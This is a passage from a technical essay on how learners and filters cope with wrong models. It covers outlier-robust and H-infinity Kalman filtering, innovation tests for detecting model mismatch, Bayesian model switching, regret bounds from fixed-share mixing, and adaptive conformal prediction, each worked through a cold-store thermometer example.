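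If a loose wire makes the cold-store thermometer read 100 degrees too high for one hour, the Kalman filter's estimate jumps by half of that, 50 degrees. To measure this kind of sensitivity, Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, use the posterior influence function. Let y be the reading the filter should have received and y′ the corrupted one. The influence of y′ is

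D( belief after y′ ‖ belief after y )

and a filter is outlier-robust if this stays below some limit however extreme y′ is.

A Kalman filter's reported variance P doesn't depend on the reading, so the two beliefs differ only in their means, by K · (y′ − y). The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance:

influence = K² · (y′ − y)² / (2P)

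In the cold store this is (y′ − y)² / 8, which has no upper limit.

The remedy of Duran-Martin and colleagues, the weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF), is a form of tempering in which the power depends on the reading. Write ν for the innovation. One of their choices is

power = 1 / (1 + ν²/c²)

where c sets how large an innovation has to be before the filter discounts it. Raising a Gaussian likelihood to a power is the same as dividing its variance by that power, so the filter can use the Kalman equations with r · (1 + ν²/c²) in place of r. The estimate then moves by

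P⁻ · ν / (P⁻ + r + r · ν²/c²)

For small ν this is nearly the Kalman update. For large ν the ν² in the denominator dominates, so the movement shrinks back towards zero. It is greatest when ν² = c² · (P⁻ + r) / r, where it equals

c · P⁻ / (2 · √(r · (P⁻ + r)))

With P⁻ = r = 2, this is 0.35 · c, so when c = 4 no reading can move the estimate by more than 1.41 degrees.

| Innovation | Kalman: estimate moves by | WoLF: estimate moves by | WoLF: reported variance afterwards |
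|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.74 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.16 | 2.00 |

The reported variance rises towards the predicted variance of 2, which is correct if the filter has learned almost nothing from the reading. Duran-Martin and colleagues also describe a version that ignores a reading completely once its innovation exceeds a threshold.

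They tested both on a standard problem, tracking an object in two dimensions, with 500 runs of 1,000 steps. In one set of runs the measurement noise had very heavy tails, and in the other 5% of the measurements were centred on twice the true position. WoLF tracked the object well in both sets and ran as fast as a Kalman filter. Two older robust filters took up to about five times as long, and each failed on at least one of the sets. They tuned every filter's settings on the first run, which a designer cannot do without knowing the true states.

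*Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (Reimann and Reich, 2026) extends the idea to ensemble Kalman filters, which weather forecasters use because the atmosphere has too many variables for a full variance calculation. An ensemble filter represents its belief by a few dozen simulated states and estimates the variances from their spread. The paper replaces the log-likelihood with a different measure of fit called diffusion score matching. The update is still Gaussian and has bounded influence. Unlike WoLF, the filter gives up to twice the normal weight to a reading that agrees well with the prediction.

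That makes the filter slightly overconfident when the model is right. With one sensor and the default setting, a reading adds on average 31% more precision than it should, but the excess disappears with many sensors. The simulations corrupted up to a quarter of the readings with noise up to 27.5 times the normal size. The table shows how often 90% intervals contained the true value. Its second and fourth columns give the median over all levels of corruption. The atmosphere model is simplified and has 40 variables.

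| Filter | Tracking, model right | Tracking, all levels | Atmosphere, model right | Atmosphere, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 64% | 92% | 12% |
| WoLF | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| Score matching | 86% | 86% | 92% | 91% |

The score-matching filter was somewhat more accurate overall than WoLF under corruption, although Reimann and Reich think retuning WoLF would reduce the difference. When the model was right, the standard filter was the most accurate on both atmosphere models they tried.

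Reimann and Reich also prove a stability theorem. The filter's expected reported variance stays bounded, whatever process generates the data, if the readings over some fixed number of steps reveal the whole state, the noise in the model never vanishes, the innovations have a bounded mean square, and the dynamics meet some technical conditions. The condition on the innovations is hard to guarantee because they depend on the filter's own estimates. Reimann and Reich can guarantee it when the dynamics shrink every state, but not for chaotic systems like the atmosphere. The theorem also doesn't bound the filter's error, which they leave for future work.

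Bounded influence slows the response when surprising readings are correct. If the room really does warm by 20 degrees, WoLF will treat the first correct readings as outliers. With c = 4, and ignoring noise, its estimate takes 11 hours to come within 1 degree of the new temperature, compared with 5 for the Kalman filter. While WoLF is discounting readings, its reported variance grows, which slowly raises the gain. Without that growth, the estimate would take about 19 hours. The version with a threshold can keep rejecting every reading until the room happens to drift back towards the old estimate.

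### Guarding against the worst disturbance

A different approach makes no assumptions about how likely any disturbance is. H-infinity filtering, which control theorists developed in the 1980s and 1990s and which takes its name from a space of functions, treats the disturbances as arbitrary sequences, as if an opponent had chosen them. The designer picks a number γ, and the filter guarantees that for every sequence of disturbances

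Σ error² ≤ γ² · ( initial error² / P(0) + Σ w² / q + Σ v² / r )

The sums run over time, and engineers call such sums of squares energies, so γ² limits the ratio of error energy to disturbance energy. The symbols are the same as in the cold store example, but q and r are now only weights that reflect how large a disturbance of each kind the designer considers normal.

The filter uses the Kalman equations with one change. In the Kalman update, 1/P equals 1/P⁻ + 1/r. The H-infinity filter instead uses

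1/P = 1/P⁻ + 1/r − 1/γ²

so each reading adds less certainty and the gain stays higher. As γ grows, the extra term vanishes and the Kalman filter returns. If γ is too small, the right-hand side becomes negative at some point, and no filter can give the guarantee.

In the cold store, the Kalman filter's worst ratio is 3, which a long, constant disturbance approaches. Asking for a lower limit has the following effect:

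| Limit on the ratio, γ² | Gain | Mean squared error if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kalman filter) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| 2.1 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| 2 (the lowest possible) | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At the lowest limit, the filter's estimate is just the latest reading. A designer can get most of the worst-case improvement with a 10% increase in ordinary error. But a high gain lets false readings through, so this filter protects against lasting disturbances and increases the harm from outliers, the opposite of WoLF. The guarantee also limits only the total error, so it allows a short burst of large error.

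A mistake in the dynamics fits this description only if its energy is limited. Suppose again that x grows by 1% per step while the model holds it constant. The mistake, 0.01 · x, is then part of w. The Kalman filter's error settles at about 1% of x, so the ratio of error energy to disturbance energy stays within its limit, but both energies grow forever. The guarantee therefore still holds even though the error grows without bound.

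If the mistakes grow with the error itself rather than with x, the guarantee can still be useful. Let E be the error energy, and suppose the disturbance energy is at most D + δ² · E, where D comes from outside and δ measures how strongly errors cause further mistakes. Then

E ≤ γ² · (D + δ² · E)

which, if γ · δ is below 1, rearranges to

E ≤ γ² · D / (1 − γ² · δ²)

With γ² = 2.1 and δ² = 0.1, the error energy is at most 2.7 times D. If δ² is 0.5 instead, the argument gives no bound. Control engineers call it the small-gain argument and use it to check whether a loop with an imperfect model is stable. It requires the designer to know δ in advance.

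Two related methods keep the probabilistic model but allow for errors in it. A risk-sensitive filter minimises the average of an exponential function of the total squared error, so rare large errors count for much more than in a Kalman filter. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, this leads to the same equations as H-infinity filtering, with the risk parameter in the role of 1/γ². A distributionally robust filter minimises the worst average error over all distributions within some distance of the model's, measured for instance by KL divergence or Wasserstein distance. Its guarantee holds if the true distribution lies within that distance, but choosing a larger distance than necessary makes the filter less accurate.

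### Judging a belief by its predictions

WoLF cannot help when the model is always wrong, because a filter that treats every reading as an outlier learns nothing. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) makes this objection and proposes a filter that increases its uncertainty when its predictions fail, instead of giving the readings less weight.

Bayes' rule has an equivalent form as a minimisation. Let ξ be the predicted belief and g(y | x) the likelihood. The Bayesian update is the belief π that minimises

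average over π of ( −log g(y | x) ) + D(π ‖ ξ)

The first term rewards fitting the reading and the second penalises moving away from the prediction. Shen and colleagues swap the logarithm and the average:

−log( average over π of g(y | x) ) + D(π ‖ ξ)

Bayes' rule weights each state in the belief by how well that state alone explains the reading, instead of evaluating the belief as a whole, as the new rule does. A wide belief may predict well even if most of its states predict badly, so the filter can do better by staying uncertain. When the unknown quantity is fixed, this type of belief is meant to narrow to a single value only if the model is right.

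The exact solution need not be Gaussian, so they look for the best Gaussian one. With a single directly measured variable, the gain becomes

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + P + r)

where P is the new reported variance, which a computer finds numerically and which now depends on the innovation. In the cold store, with P⁻ = r = 2, P is 1.24 if the innovation is zero, 2 if it is 3, and 24 if it is 20. A Kalman filter would report 1 each time. So a surprising reading moves the estimate only a little but greatly widens the belief, and the next reading then has a large effect.

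Suppose a reading is 20 degrees above the prediction, and all later readings are exact. The reading may be false, or the room may really have warmed by 20 degrees. In this example, WoLF and the predictive filter start from the Kalman filter's usual belief.

| Filter | Estimate first moves by | Hours until within 1 degree, reading false | Hours until within 1 degree, change real |
|---|---|---|---|
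| Kalman | 10.0 | 5 | 5 |
| H-infinity, γ² = 2.1 | 15.6 | 3 | 2 |
| WoLF, c = 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 11 |
| Predictive | 1.4 | 2 | 5 |

The first reading can't show which of the two has happened. In effect, WoLF treats it as false, H-infinity treats it as real, and the predictive filter waits for the second reading.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. They tracked an object in two dimensions, in 500 runs of 1,000 steps. WoLF had the lowest error when only the measurements had outliers. The predictive filter did better when the object's motion had heavy-tailed noise, and especially when the object made manoeuvres that the model left out. In a test on a 60-variable atmosphere model whose driving forces sometimes changed, two filters that reject outliers did worse than an ordinary extended Kalman filter. After each change, they kept rejecting correct readings.

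The predictive filter has no settings to tune, but it was 10 to 20 times slower than a Kalman filter. It also overstates its uncertainty when the model is right. In the cold store, a typical innovation is 2 degrees, and after an innovation of that size the filter gives a variance of 1.5 instead of the correct value of 1.

Little has been proved about this filter so far. Shen and colleagues state that one update never moves the estimate further than a Kalman update from the same belief. With one variable, this follows from the formula for the gain. Their proof for several variables does not establish the general claim, because it uses the predicted variance in place of the updated variance that appears in the Kalman gain. They also prove no bound on the error over time. The filter reacts only to failed predictions, so it cannot correct for the thermometer that reads 5 degrees high.

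## Can a learner notice that its model is wrong, and recover?

The predictive filter widens its belief after a failed prediction but keeps the same model. A learner could also treat failed predictions as evidence against the model itself, which is called mismatch detection. In a Kalman filter, engineers usually look for this evidence in the innovations.

### Testing the innovations

If the model is right, the innovations average zero, have variance P⁻ + r, and are uncorrelated with each other. They have to be uncorrelated because the filter already makes the best use of past readings. If one high innovation made another likely, a better filter could have used the first to predict the second. With Gaussian noise, each normalized square

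ν² / (P⁻ + r)

follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The sum of n of them follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, which has mean n and variance 2n.

In the cold store P⁻ + r is 4, so the normalized squares from one day should add up to about 24. They exceed 43 only 1% of the time, so an engineer can set an alarm at 43. The faults from earlier sections change the innovations in different ways:

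| Fault | Average innovation | Average normalized square | Correlation of successive innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Room warms by 1 degree an hour | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Thermometer's variance is 8 instead of 2 | 0 | 3 | −0.17 |
| Room's hourly variance is 4 instead of 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Thermometer reads 5 degrees high | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No single test suits every fault. Once the filter has settled, the chi-square alarm detects the failing compressor on about 64% of days. A test on the average innovation, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, detects it on about 99% of days.

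The correlation between successive innovations helps an engineer decide whether to raise or lower the gain of a Kalman filter that has diverged. The squared innovations can't settle this, because they are larger than expected both when the thermometer is noisier than the model assumes and when the room's temperature varies more than it assumes. But if the gain is too high, the filter overshoots and successive innovations tend to have opposite signs, while if it is too low, the filter lags and they tend to have the same sign. Detecting the correlation takes time, because an estimate from n innovations has a standard error of about 1/√n. The correlations in the table reach two standard errors after about 144 hours for the thermometer and 64 for the room.

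### A fault that leaves no trace

The biased thermometer passes all three tests and, as the first section noted, would pass any other. To see why, let the sensor have a constant bias b while the state follows a random walk:

x(t) = x(t−1) + w(t), y(t) = x(t) + b + v(t)

Now define z(t) = x(t) + b. Adding a constant to a random walk gives another random walk with the same steps, so

z(t) = z(t−1) + w(t), y(t) = z(t) + v(t)

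This is the filter's model with z in place of x. The filter is therefore optimal for z, and once the effect of its starting belief has faded, its innovations have the same statistics as those of a filter with a correct model. But its estimate of x is wrong by b on average, however large b is and however long the filter runs.

If the bias appears suddenly, the innovations jump by b and return to normal over the next few hours. They would do the same if the room had really warmed by b degrees.

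The bias becomes detectable if the model includes some information about where x should be. Suppose the room's temperature is pulled back towards a known set point, so that a deviation shrinks by 10% an hour (a = 0.9). A bias of 5 degrees then makes the innovations average 0.96 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.94. After about 37 hours, the average is three standard errors from zero. But a correct thermometer in a room whose set point is 5 degrees higher than the model assumes would produce exactly the same innovations, so the test can show that something is wrong but not whether to repair the thermometer or correct the set point.

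Another thermometer would help, as long as it does not share the first one's bias. Two thermometers with the same manufacturing defect will give the same wrong reading.

### What it costs to change a belief

A Bayesian learner with a long history responds slowly to a change, even when the data show it clearly. Suppose the learner is deciding whether a coin lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, and the true figure is 60%. Each head raises the log-odds in favour of 60% by 0.405, and each tail lowers them by the same amount. In 1,000 flips there are about 200 more heads than tails, so the log-odds reach about 81. If the coin then changes to 40%, the log-odds fall by 0.081 per flip on average. The learner needs about 1,000 more flips to return to even odds, and for nearly all of that time it is almost certain of the wrong hypothesis.

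Exponential forgetting shrinks the old log-odds before adding each new flip:

new log-odds = 0.98 · old log-odds + evidence from the new flip

With a steady 60% coin, the log-odds settle around 0.081 / 0.02 = 4.05, which corresponds to odds of 58 to 1. When the coin changes, they move towards −4.05, and after t flips they average

−4.05 + 8.11 · 0.98ᵗ

This reaches zero after about 34 flips, whether the learner has seen a thousand flips before the change or a million. Forgetting therefore makes a fixed recovery deadline possible, at least on average, which ordinary Bayesian updating did not. The price is lasting uncertainty:

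| Factor per flip | Typical odds for the right hypothesis | Flips until even odds after a change | Time spent favouring the wrong hypothesis if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.3 to 1 | 7 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 5 to 1 | 14 | 10% |
| 0.98 | 58 to 1 | 34 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 3,300 to 1 | 69 | 0.2% |
| 1 (after 1,000 flips) | Over 10³⁵ to 1 | 1,000 | Almost none |

The right factor depends on how often the coin changes, which the learner may not know. The next section covers methods that track a changing best hypothesis, with guarantees that hold for any data.

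A learner can also keep all its evidence until a test raises an alarm that the coin has changed. In 50 flips, a 60% coin produces 30 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. After the change the average is 20, nearly three standard deviations lower, so a test on the last 50 flips will usually raise an alarm soon after all 50 come from the changed coin. The learner can then reset to even odds, and needs about 50 more flips to reach 58 to 1 in favour of the new hypothesis. Between alarms it can be as confident as the evidence allows. But each false alarm discards good evidence, and recovery is as slow as before when a change is too small for the test to detect.

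Resetting also helps only if some hypothesis fits the new data. If the new coin is fair, 40% and 60% fit equally badly, so the belief wanders between them after every reset, and the learner needs a new hypothesis.

### Which wrong models survive competition

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a learner who can replace her model. She uses one model at a time to update her beliefs and choose her actions, and compares it with a rival model. For each model, she computes the likelihood of all the data so far, averaged over the model's hypotheses with their prior weights. The Bayes factor is the rival's likelihood divided by the current model's. She switches to the rival if the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α > 1, and can later switch back by the same rule.

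Unlike a chi-square test, this rule is relative. She keeps a model that predicts badly if the rival predicts no better.

Ba proves that some wrong models can survive forever against any rival, including the correct model. A model has this property, for a suitable prior, exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that can last. This means the model perfectly predicts the results of some set of actions, and a learner who used only this model would have a positive probability of eventually sticking to those actions. If the data did not depend on the learner's actions, any model that predicted the data imperfectly would eventually lose to the correct one.

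Ba's example is an overconfident worker whose average output is (effort + ability) × return. His ability is 1 and the return is 2, but he is sure that his ability is 3 and considers returns of 1, 2 and 3 possible. Effort costs him half its square. If he believes the return is 1, his best effort is 1, and he expects an output of (1 + 3) × 1 = 4. The true average is (1 + 1) × 2, which is also 4. A colleague might suggest the correct model, but the Bayes factor wouldn't favor it, because both models predict the same output at this effort. After the cost of effort, he earns an average of 3.5 per round, but an effort of 2 would earn him 4.

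An effort of 2 would also expose the mistake, since his model would predict an output of 5 and he would get 6 on average. With noise of variance 1, each such round would add an average of 0.5 to the log of the Bayes factor. A threshold of 20 has a log of about 3, so about six rounds would be enough. So whether he escapes depends on what he believes at the start, before he has settled on low effort.

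An underconfident worker can end up abandoning his wrong model. Suppose the worker thinks his ability is 0 and considers the same three returns. He settles on a return of 3 and an effort of 3, expects an output of 9, and gets 8. The mismatch persists, so he will eventually adopt the correct model if he considers it. If he had also thought a return of 8/3 possible, his model would have fit perfectly and could have survived. In a later version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba finds that overconfidence survives and underconfidence does not for a wide range of parameters.

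A very high threshold α delays a switch, but if the current model keeps predicting worse than the rival, the Bayes factor grows without limit and eventually passes any threshold. The threshold also affects how much prior weight a model needs to survive. To survive against every rival, a model must give at least 1/α of its prior weight to the hypotheses that its lasting self-confirming equilibria support, which is 5% when α = 20.

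A similar calculation bounds the chance that the learner abandons a correct model. If the model gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of p, its likelihood is always at least p times the true likelihood. By an inequality that Ba uses, the chance that a rival's likelihood ever exceeds p · α times the true one is at most 1/(p · α). With p = 0.5 and a threshold of α = 20, the learner therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever abandoning the correct model. With p = 0.05, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Lowering the threshold makes it easier to abandon a wrong model, but also easier to abandon a correct one after unlucky data.

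This is why a simple wrong model can be more durable than a complicated correct one, which spreads its prior weight over many hypotheses. In one of Ba's applications, people who don't fully allow for media bias can replace a correct view of politics with a cruder, two-sided one.

Ba finds that surviving against all nearby rivals is as demanding for a model as surviving against all rivals, because if the model predicts imperfectly, mixing a little of the truth into each of its hypotheses gives a nearby model that predicts better. This does not hold if the learner considers only rivals of a certain form, such as other straight lines. If she considers too many rivals at once, one of them may fit the noise so well that she abandons even the true model.

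### Becoming more cautious instead

Often nobody has a better model to offer. Lanzani (2023), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, considers an agent who keeps his hypotheses and updates them by Bayes' rule, but acts more cautiously when they fit badly. Under each hypothesis q, he values an action at

min over p of ( average payoff under p + D(p ‖ q) / λ )

and then averages these values according to his belief. The minimum runs over all distributions p of the outcome, and the second term penalises those far from q. The number λ measures his concern that the model is wrong. When λ is close to zero, he simply uses the average payoff under q. As λ grows, the value approaches the worst payoff that q allows.

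His concern depends on how well the hypotheses have fit so far:

λ(t) = (best log-likelihood without the model − best log-likelihood within it) / β(t)

If the model is wrong, the numerator grows in proportion to the number of observations t, so the long-run result depends on how fast β grows. If β grows faster than t, the concern fades, and if the agent's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as it would if he had never doubted his model. If β grows more slowly than t, the concern grows without limit and he eventually guards against the worst case, even when his model is only slightly wrong. If β(t) = c · t, the concern approaches the KL divergence of the best-fitting hypothesis divided by c. Lanzani calls this last kind of agent statistically sophisticated.

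Such an agent may never settle on one action. For example, suppose he can take a gamble that pays 10 or −5, or decline and receive nothing. His only hypothesis is that the two payoffs are equally likely. The gamble is worth 2.5 to him if his concern λ is 0 and 1.1 if it is 0.05, and he prefers to decline once λ exceeds 0.096. Now suppose the gamble actually pays 10 in 80% of rounds, and let c = 0.8. If he always gambled, λ would rise to 0.24, so he eventually stops. Declining has exactly the result he expects, which lowers his average misfit and therefore λ, until he gambles again. In the long run he gambles in 0.096 / 0.24 = 40% of rounds.

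If the gamble pays 10 in only 20% of rounds, the misfit is the same and he again gambles 40% of the time. His concern measures how wrong the model is, but not whether the error is in his favour. In the good case he earns 2.8 per round when he could have had 7, and in the bad case he loses 0.8 when he could have lost nothing. Making c ten times smaller cuts the loss to 0.08 but also the gain to 0.28.

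For problems in which actions don't affect outcomes, Lanzani proves that, for any chosen margin, some value of c keeps the agent's average payoff within that margin of the most he could guarantee himself. If the model is close enough to the truth, the same c also keeps his average payoff within that margin of the best possible average. An agent who always trusts his model fails to achieve the first guarantee in some problems, and one who always prepares for the worst case fails to achieve the second.

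Lanzani uses the theory to explain cycles in monetary policy. In his example, a central bank's model leaves out that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under a conservative policy the model fits well, so the bank becomes confident enough to try the aggressive policy. The results then surprise the bank, and it becomes cautious again. If c is small enough, neither policy can last.

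### Detection without recovery in a retrieval agent

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) applies innovation tests to an agent that searches for text. The agent receives a question from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require several pieces of evidence, and retrieves one passage at each of 30 steps. A pretrained language model turns each passage into a vector, and the agent represents its current understanding as another. The innovation is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is small when the new passage covers what the agent expects. The test raises an alarm when the normalized squared innovation, averaged over the last three steps, exceeds the 95th percentile of its values in normal operation.

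From step 5 onwards, Or sent the search tool a query from a different question, so it returned genuine passages about the wrong subject. One version of the agent kept adapting to these passages. Another had a controller that responded to an alarm by switching to a fallback tool, changing how strongly new passages moved the agent's state, and rolling that state back towards an earlier one.

The controlled agent detected the mismatch in 79% of 120 episodes, on average about eight steps after it began. It recovered in only about three of those episodes (3%). The paper concludes that a system can reliably detect a problem without being able to fix it.

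The agent without a controller seemed to be doing better by its own measure, because its innovations fell again as it adapted to the wrong passages. Meanwhile, its state moved far from the original question. If each passage moves the state 35% of the way towards itself, as the reported gain of 0.35 suggests, less than 12% of the original state remains after five misrouted steps. The passages then match the agent's expectations because it has come to expect the wrong subject. The agent ended up with a stable but false belief, as the Kalman filter did with the biased thermometer.

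Or also tested the controller with parts removed:

| Version | Mismatch detected | Recovered, of those detected |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 7% | 0% |
| Full controller | 79% | 3% |
| Without rollback | 100% | 11% |
| Without gain changes | 100% | 19% |
| Without fallback tool | 78% | 0% |

Without the fallback tool, no episode recovered. This makes sense because no internal adjustment can correct an agent whose only source keeps returning answers to the wrong question. The experiment is weak evidence that recovery is impossible without the tool, though, because a controller with a true recovery rate of 3% would still have no recoveries in about 94 detections roughly 6% of the time.

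Removing either of the other two components raised the recovery rate. These results contradict the claim in the paper's discussion that rollback makes recovery more frequent. The higher rates may not be improvements. In Or's paper, an episode counts as recovered once the average normalized square falls to 85% of the alarm threshold, and an agent can achieve this by adapting to the wrong passages. Or notes that the agent adapts more aggressively without gain changes.

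The detection rates are also hard to interpret. In the published algorithm, the controller does nothing until the first alarm, so agents with and without it should set off that alarm equally often. The reported rates are 79% and 7%, and Or treats the difference as evidence that monitoring is valuable without explaining how it arises. This was a small test by a single author, on one dataset and with an agent that was not built to answer questions well. It illustrates how a system can detect an error without recovering from it, but its percentages are weak evidence about other systems.

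### When the damage cannot be undone

So far, recovery has meant that a belief or an error measure returns to normal. If the learner has been acting on the wrong belief, the effects of its actions on the world may remain even after that recovery.

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's choices. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that is trained on recordings. The car learns that having just braked is the best predictor of braking, so when it brakes once by mistake on the road, it keeps braking.

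The harm done by such mistakes depends on whether an expert could recover from them. Suppose the program chooses wrongly with probability ε at each of T steps, and each bad step adds at most 1 to its total loss. Its average total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T² · ε, because one mistake can spoil every later step. If an expert who took over after any single mistake could always limit the resulting loss to u, the bound is u · T · ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the program makes about one mistake per run. If an expert could recover from every mistake with a loss of at most 5, the program's average excess loss is at most 5. If the first mistake ruins every later step, the average is about 368 out of a possible 1,000.

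Spencer and colleagues distinguish cases by what the recordings contain. In the hardest case, the program cannot represent the expert's behaviour exactly and also reaches situations that the expert never visited. The recordings then don't show it how to recover, and its error can grow with T² unless the expert can give more demonstrations. If the recordings cover every situation the program will reach, even if some are rare, a simulator can take the place of more demonstrations. Neither demonstrations nor a simulator will help if the expert could not recover from the situation either, because u is then as large as the number of steps left in the run.

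Some measures of recoverability leave out this kind of loss. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) studies language-model agents whose calls to software tools sometimes fail. It measures recoverability by how much more an agent loses than one with the best recovery policy, and predicts this from the agent's success rate and the cost of its attempts. In the paper's tests, the predictions were within 5% of observed values. But the paper caps the loss at each step and discounts later steps by a factor of 0.9, so a failure that lasts forever counts for at most ten times the largest possible loss in a single step. That limit may be reasonable for a failed database query, which the agent can repeat, but not for a deleted database.

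When harm is irreversible, the model has to be corrected before the damage occurs. Suppose the cold store is at −18 degrees, its goods spoil above −12, and the compressor begins to fail. If the store warms by one degree an hour, the engineer has six hours to act. The innovations average only 1 degree in the first hour and approach 2 later. A test on the average of the six hourly innovations, with a 1% false alarm rate, detects the failure in about 39% of cases. After a few more hours an alarm is almost certain and the engineer can correct the model, but the goods have already spoiled. Allowing a 10% false alarm rate raises the chance of detection within six hours to about 78%. This is probably worthwhile if a false alarm costs a technician's visit and a missed failure costs the whole stock.

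## Which guarantees hold whatever the data?

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume something about how the data arise, for example that observations are independent or that disturbances stay below some limit. A few guarantees need no such assumption and hold even if an opponent chooses every observation. Most of these bound the learner's regret rather than its error. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best member of a comparison class on the same data.

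### The mixture bound

The first section's bound on log loss takes two lines to prove. A Bayesian learner forecasts with the average of its hypotheses, weighted by its current belief, so the probability it gives to a whole sequence of observations x is

P(x) = Σ P(h) · P(x | h) ≥ P(h) · P(x | h)

for any single hypothesis h, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as each of them. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

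−log P(x) ≤ −log P(x | h) + log( 1 / P(h) )

The left side is the learner's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the hypothesis's. With 100 equally weighted hypotheses, the learner's loss never exceeds the best hypothesis's by more than log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), however many observations there are. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, give this proof and add that the learner never beats the best hypothesis in hindsight, since the average of the hypotheses' probabilities cannot exceed the largest one.

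If every hypothesis predicts badly, so does the learner. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails, and the 100 hypotheses all treat the flips as independent, each with a different bias. The best hypothesis, a fair coin, loses 6,931 nats over 10,000 flips. The learner loses at most 4.6 nats more, as the bound guarantees, but a forecaster who knew the pattern would have lost less than one nat in total.

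### When the best hypothesis changes

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time for 5,000 flips and 20% of the time for the next 5,000, and the learner's only two hypotheses are these probabilities. Each hypothesis is right for half the flips and badly wrong for the other half, so each loses about 9,160 nats on average. The mixture bound allows the learner a loss this large. A forecaster who switched hypotheses at the right moment would lose only about 5,000 nats.

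The fixed-share method of Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, competes with forecasters who switch. It calls the hypotheses experts, because they can be any forecasting methods at all. After each observation, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Then every expert gives up a fraction s of its weight, and the learner divides the total equally among all k experts:

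new weight = (1 − s) · Bayesian weight + s / k

No weight can fall below s / k, so an expert that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly. At s = 0 the learner does ordinary Bayesian updating, and at s = 1 it always uses a plain average.

The sharing step is the prediction step of a filter whose hidden state is the identity of the best expert, which changes at random with probability s. Koolen and de Rooij use this to prove the regret bound. Fixed-share is a Bayesian mixture over sequences of experts, so the two-line proof applies to it. If a sequence divides t observations into m segments, with one expert for each, its prior weight is at least

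(1/k)ᵐ · sᵐ⁻¹ · (1 − s)ᵗ⁻ᵐ

The learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of the sequence by at most

m · log k + (m − 1) · log(1/s) + (t − m) · log( 1/(1 − s) )

The real switches need not be random, because random switching is only part of the learner's calculation. Each switch adds log k to the bound for the choice of a new expert and log(1/s) for its timing, and each observation without a switch adds about s. For the coin that changes once, s = 0.0001 gives a bound of 11.6 nats, while the ordinary mixture loses about 4,160.

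The method needs a value for s in advance. With 100 experts, 10,000 observations and four switches, the bound depends on it as follows:

| Rate s | Choosing five experts | Timing four switches | Observations without a switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 23.0 | 46.1 | 0.1 | 69.2 |
| 0.0004 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 4.0 | 58.3 |
| 0.01 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 100.5 | 141.9 |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 9.2 | 1,053.1 | 1,085.3 |

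The best rate is the actual frequency of switches, 0.0004, and each switch then adds about 13 nats. A rate 40 times too low raises the bound only a little here, while one 25 times too high more than doubles it. There are about 4 × 10²⁴ ways to choose four switching times and five experts, and a mixture that gave each its own weight would have a bound of 56.7 nats. Fixed-share comes close to that bound with only 100 weights. It predicts nearly as well as the best sequence, although, as Herbster and Warmuth point out, it does not identify that sequence.

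With a fixed s, the bound keeps growing even after the switches stop. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) describes a variant whose bound depends on the time of the last switch rather than the total number of observations. This bound is somewhat weaker when there are many switches.

Like exponential forgetting, fixed-share can limit recovery time. For the learner choosing between 40% and 60%, a rate of 1% keeps the odds below 200 to 1. After the coin's bias changes, the learner needs at most about 70 flips on average to return to even odds, however long the bias had been constant.

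### Controlling the error rate

Conformal prediction can turn any forecaster's predictions into intervals meant to contain the next value, say, 90% of the time. It records the sizes of past forecast errors and makes the next interval just wide enough to have covered 90% of them. This gives the right coverage if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. If the forecaster gets worse over time, its past errors tend to be smaller than its new ones, so the intervals are too narrow and miss too often.

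Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this with feedback. Their interval leaves out a share a(t) of the past errors, and they adjust that share after every observation:

a(t+1) = a(t) + γ · (α − miss(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and miss(t) is 1 if the value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers a by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises a by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Engineers call this integral control, where the miss rate is the output, α is the set point, and a adds up all past deviations from the set point.

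The guarantee follows by adding up the updates over T steps:

Σ (miss(t) − α) = ( a(1) − a(T+1) ) / γ

The right side stays bounded because a cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When a is below 0, the interval is the whole number line, which cannot miss, so a rises again. When a is above 1, the interval is empty and has to miss, so a falls. It therefore always lies between −γ and 1 + γ, and

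|average miss rate − α| ≤ ( max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + γ ) / (γ · T)

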